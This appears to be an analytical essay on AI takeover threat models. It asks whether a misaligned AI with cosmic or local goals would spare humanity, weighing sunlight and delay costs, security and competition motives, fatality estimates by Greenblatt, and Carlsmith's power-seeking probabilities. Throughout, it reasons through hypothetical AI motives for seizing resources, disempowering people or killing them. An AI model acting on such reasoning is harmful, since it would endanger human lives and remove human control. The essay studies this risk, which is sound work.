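The AI could do the same damage without killing anyone. If it wanted to keep one planet safe forever, it might ban rockets and rival AI systems. In the discussion of his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares mentions a future in which people never leave the Solar System and remain "shackled forever to a low tech level", though he thinks it unlikely. People living under such an AI might be comfortable, but by the cosmic standard they would have lost almost as much as if they had died. This would still be an existential catastrophe, since the term covers any permanent and drastic loss of potential.

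An AI has a reason to hold people back permanently only if its goals continue to apply. An AI whose goals cover only the next hour could kill everyone within that hour, but if anyone survived, it would have no reason to stop them from rebuilding afterwards. An AI with time-limited goals therefore threatens the endowment mainly through extinction or damage so severe that people never recover.

Galaxies that nobody uses could still be used later. If another intelligent species evolved on Earth within a hundred million years, it could still reach about 98% of the galaxies that are within reach now. But if a paperclip maximizer had already spread through those galaxies, it would have turned them into paperclips.

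### Cosmic goals with Earth spared

An AI might take the rest of the universe and leave people alone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AI systems have minimal goodwill toward humanity and keep it alive because doing so takes a tiny share of their resources. If those systems also keep their values from drifting, this goodwill can last indefinitely, but people never regain control.

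If the AI left people the solar system, they would keep one of the 2 × 10^20 stars that Bostrom thinks fast probes could reach. By his figures, the Sun could power 10^38 simulated lives, compared with 10^58 for the whole endowment. If value is proportional to the number of lives, humanity would lose all but one part in 10^20 of its future's value. If value grows only with the logarithm of that number, humanity would keep about two-thirds. Even if people kept only the Earth, with room for 10^16 lives over the next billion years, they would keep more than a quarter of the value on the logarithmic measure.

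If an AI spares Earth but takes the rest of the universe, that is a catastrophe mainly to people who think the trillionth galaxy matters about as much as the first. People now alive might hardly notice the loss, and some might gain if the AI shared its medicine. But "sparing" can also mean much less. The AI might let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then let civilization end, wreck the Earth's surface and keep people in shelters, or copy their minds onto computers and use the planet for something else.

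### What the converted galaxies might contain

The cosmic loss also depends on what the AI builds. Paperclips have no value to anyone except the AI, but an AI that spreads across galaxies might fill them with minds, and those minds might have lives that go well or badly. If V(AI) is the value of what it creates, and V(human) is what humanity would otherwise have achieved, the share of potential lost is:

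1 − V(AI) / V(human)

If the AI's galaxies were a tenth as valuable as ours would have been, 90% of the potential value would be lost. If they contained as much suffering as ours would have contained happiness, the loss would be 200%.

Carlsmith considers several reasons for optimism, including that the AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their lives, or that developers might have given them some human values. He doubts that all very intelligent minds will come to want the right things. Thorstad notes that a critic could also deny that a future without humanity would be a catastrophe, because our replacements might be wiser than we are or because our own descendants might suffer.

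In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that training might leave an AI with distorted preferences about humans, because humans feature so heavily in that training. He thinks the result could be a universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably far better than one designed to produce suffering.

An AI with local goals doesn't risk creating suffering on a large scale. If it kills everyone and stops there, the galaxies stay empty and humanity loses its entire cosmic endowment. Someone who worries more about vast suffering than about missing happiness could reasonably prefer that outcome to an AI that spares Earth but fills the galaxies with miserable minds.

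### The price of sunlight

Whether people would survive an AI with cosmic goals depends partly on what it would cost to spare them. Sunlight is the obvious place to start. The Sun shines in all directions, and the Earth blocks a disc of radius R at a distance d. The share that reaches it is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R = 6.4 × 10^6 metres and d = 1.5 × 10^11 metres, the Earth receives about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light, or roughly 5 parts in 10 billion. An AI that built a Dyson sphere could leave a hole for the Earth's sunlight and collect all the rest.

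Some enthusiasts for faster AI development conclude that a superintelligence would have no need of the Earth. Yudkowsky replies by comparing the sunlight that reaches Earth, as a share of the Sun's output, to the same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune. He puts that fortune at $170 billion, which makes the share $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he would barely miss it; he needs some reason to want to. People could try to buy their sunlight, but an AI would sell it only if they could use it to produce something the AI valued more than what it could produce with that sunlight itself.

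If the AI cared about people, the size of the Solar System wouldn't matter, because keeping them alive takes little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The Sun's size means that sparing us would take a smaller share of the energy available to the AI, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to spare us.

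Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would kill us, for three reasons:

- The living things on Earth contain energy that it can burn.
- It would also use the Sun, and the Earth would freeze.
- People who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a rival.

One objection is that asteroids and stars offer far more energy than living things do. He replies that the AI can take both, as long as it gets more energy out of the biosphere than it spends collecting it. *On Eating the Sun* gives a reason to expect the AI to use the Sun early: the Sun is only eight light minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years.

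The point about burning living things for energy is the weakest. Soares recalls, without having checked, that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. If so, a completed Dyson sphere would need at most a few thousandths of a second to collect as much energy as the entire biosphere contains. The biosphere's energy could matter only before the AI had built much of the sphere, when a little extra might help it start sooner.

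### The price of a month's delay

In a reply to Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects that Soares gives no numbers. Christiano guesses that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He expects that its largest loss from keeping the Earth habitable would be a delayed start, by "more like a month than a year". Since the AI would lose so little, he thinks that even a tiny preference for or against our survival would decide whether it spares us.

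He also thinks that tiny preferences are common. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment, respecting gods they don't believe in, and many other things. Greenblatt reaches similar figures, putting the delay at probably less than a month and the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AI systems could eventually reach.

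Ord's astronomy supports these estimates. If three of 20 billion galaxies are lost each year, a month's delay loses a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 80 billion. But if Bostrom's fast probes lost the same share of the 2 × 10^20 stars they could reach, the month's delay would lose about 2.5 billion stars. The hole in the Dyson sphere would waste less than a billionth of one star's output.

Whether a slight preference is enough depends on how the AI weighs it against those stars. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses, and concludes that it would slow its expansion to spare people. On the figures above, it wouldn't, because it would lose eight billion points by killing all eight billion people but 2.5 trillion, about 300 times as many, by waiting a month. It would accept a delay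 of at most a little over two hours to spare them.

Christiano's comparison with human spending works better for an AI that sets aside a small share of its resources for minor causes, as many people do, or one that gains little from more stars once it has plenty. To spare Earth, an AI that adds everything up on one scale and values every star equally has to care about people as much as it cares about billions of stars, which is "a tiny preference" only in comparison with the entire universe.

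### Why an AI might not wait

The loss from delay looks small because the AI is assumed to be patient. An AI that discounts the future by 1% a year would lose about 0.08% of everything it values by waiting a month, more than 60 million times the share that a perfectly patient AI would lose. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, and more likely to accept a deal, because they care less about what they could do with the universe afterwards.

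Competition also gives an AI a reason not to delay. If several AI systems are racing to claim resources, waiting a few days hardly changes the total available, but a system that waits could lose most of its own share. Christiano thinks conflict between AI systems is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover.

Security gives an AI with cosmic goals another motive to kill people. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from us to less than one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources. But for an AI that expects to control 2 × 10^20 stars, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them all is equivalent to the certain loss of 200 billion stars, which is 80 times the loss from the month's delay. If killing people removed that risk, a strict maximizer would do it. However, an attack has its own risks and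 might make a secure AI less safe.

A weak AI has a stronger security motive for harming people than a powerful one does. Before it has won, it might threaten people to make them back down, or find that it can't protect itself without killing them. If its goals are cosmic, sparing Earth later would mean giving up only a small share of the resources it could use, but everyone may already have died by then.

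An AI with local goals could be more dangerous to people now alive than one with cosmic goals. If an AI wants the entire surface of the Earth for a data centre, leaving people enough room to live means giving up a large part of its goal. An AI that wants the galaxies could leave the whole planet alone and give up a much smaller share of its goal.

### How many people would die?

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all living people would die on average, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. He calls the subject very speculative and his notes low-effort, but he shows how he reached the figures.

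He considers deaths during the takeover, deaths from the industrial expansion that follows, and deaths caused by an AI that actively wants to kill people. For the expansion, he gives about an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, which could be concern for them or the hope of a reward from aliens who care about them. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because of impatience, competition or failure to act on such a minor aim. Together these figures give about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is sufficient. After some adjustments, he estimates about a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large part of humanity and about a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The other causes bring the total chance of extinction to about 25%.

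Others assign very different probabilities to the same steps. The commenter with the points system gives at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about us even slightly. Soares thinks making an AI care a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts the middle of Greenblatt's range. He expects people to fight back, so he thinks an AI would probably kill either relatively few of them or all of them.

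Nobody has observed an AI that could reshape a planet, so the evidence can't settle whether such an AI would spare people. Christiano's argument makes near-certain extinction hard to defend, because anyone who confidently predicts it must rule out every small motive for keeping people alive. In some kinds of AI, though, those motives would have to outweigh the value of billions of stars. Greenblatt's 85% is no better supported than the commenter's 10–15%.

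Whether an AI would spare Earth hardly matters if the loss is measured by how much of the cosmic endowment humanity keeps. An AI that spares everyone on Earth but takes the galaxies still leaves humanity with almost none of it. Greenblatt himself says that changing the chance of extinction from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change what people do, though that change would mean billions more expected deaths among people now alive.

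This difference caused an argument under Soares's post. Soares wrote that he hadn't thought much about whether a few people might survive on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, because it mattered little beside "securing the cosmic endowment in the name of Fun". A commenter replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed. The commenter argued that calling extinction almost certain misleads people if it isn't, just as climate activists would mislead them by claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, and suspected that people who say they care mainly about themselves and their loved ones would change their minds on reflection. Even if he is right, they would need accurate odds of survival in the meantime.

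### Splitting the risk into factors

*Superintelligence* contains no overall probability of catastrophe. Anyone who wants one has to break the argument into parts and estimate each of them. A simple version has four factors:

Expected loss = P(misaligned AI) × P(takeover, given misalignment) × share of potential lost × size of the potential

The scope of the AI's goal mainly affects the chance of a takeover, since an AI with more to gain will accept worse odds. Its effect on the share of humanity's potential that is lost is less straightforward, because an AI whose goal is limited to one planet can cause the loss of everything, while one with a goal that covers the universe might leave us a star. The size of that potential depends only on what the universe contains and what the person judging the loss values.

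In 2021, Carlsmith published a more detailed estimate of the risk by 2070. It has six premises, and he assigned each a probability assuming the previous ones were true. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events, gave their own figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 80% |
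| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways, together causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
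| All six | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's total is the product of his six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The superforecasters gave 1% for the whole argument, but their figures for the premises multiply to only about 0.2%. Such a mismatch can arise when a group combines its members' answers separately for each question. Carlsmith's own total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises.

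In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He has since condensed the argument for an Oxford University Press collection, as he explains in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he describes himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, but he doesn't give a new figure.

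His premises fit roughly into the four factors. The first three together give a 21% chance that people can build powerful AI systems, want to, and find safe ones much harder to build. The next two give a 26% chance that such systems then take over. The last is the chance that a takeover ruins the future, which can stand in for the share of potential lost. If the potential is Bostrom's 10^58 lives, the expected loss is about 5 × 10^56 lives.

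Combining Carlsmith's 5.4% chance of a takeover with Greenblatt's estimate that half of the people now alive would die in one gives a little over 200 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. This figure is only illustrative, because the two define a takeover slightly differently, and it leaves out what the survivors would lose.

### What satiable goals would change

If AI systems had goals that modest resources could satisfy, fewer of them would find a takeover worth the risk. The most direct way to represent this in Carlsmith's estimate is to lower the probability of the power-seeking premise and leave his other probabilities unchanged. The lower values in the table are illustrative and do not come from Carlsmith. The right-hand column also assumes that his first two premises are certain, for readers who no longer doubt that companies will be able to build the AI systems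 he describes and will want to.

| Chance of harmful power-seeking | Total with Carlsmith's other figures | Total if the first two premises are certain |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| 30% (illustrative) | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| 10% (illustrative) | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 2% (illustrative) | 0.2% | 0.3% |

If satiable goals reduce the chance of power-seeking to 10%, the expected number of deaths among people now alive falls to about a sixth, and so does the expected loss by the cosmic standard. That loss is still 8 × 10^55 lives, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's total and adds up lives would still rank the risk above almost anything else.

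Carlsmith's last premise stays at 95% in this calculation, because it applies only after humanity has permanently lost power. At that point, an AI with modest goals can deprive humanity of as much of its future as a paperclip maximizer can.

Lowering the probability of only one premise may understate how much satiable goals help. Carlsmith says that a system's safety in practice depends partly on how far ahead its goals reach, so shorter-range goals should make safe systems easier to build. They should also make trouble less likely to grow into a complete loss of human power, because an impatient AI would tend to misbehave while people could still stop it, perhaps by recalling products, passing laws or banning certain systems. An AI that wanted little might also settle for a share of power. If satiable goals halved the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises (another illustrative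 assumption), Carlsmith's total would fall from 5.1% to 0.6%.

The calculation could also overstate the benefit. Carlsmith had already allowed for limited time horizons when he gave harmful power-seeking a 65% chance, so reducing that figure because goals may be limited partly counts the same consideration twice. His premise also requires only that some systems seek power. Even if most AI systems are easily satisfied, a few might not be, and together those few might do more than $1 trillion of damage.

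Eli Lifland raises a broader objection to the method in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argues that splitting the risk into steps towards a catastrophe may lead people to underestimate it, and suggests asking instead how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith accepts that a long list of premises can lower an estimate, and that a catastrophe could happen even if one of them were false.

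Lifland's question is particularly relevant to limited goals, since an AI that takes its solar panel into the woods does nothing to make the next AI safe. If, for illustration, each new generation of AI systems had an independent 5% chance of including one with an open-ended goal and a realistic chance of taking over, the chance of at least one such system appearing within 20 generations would be about 64%.
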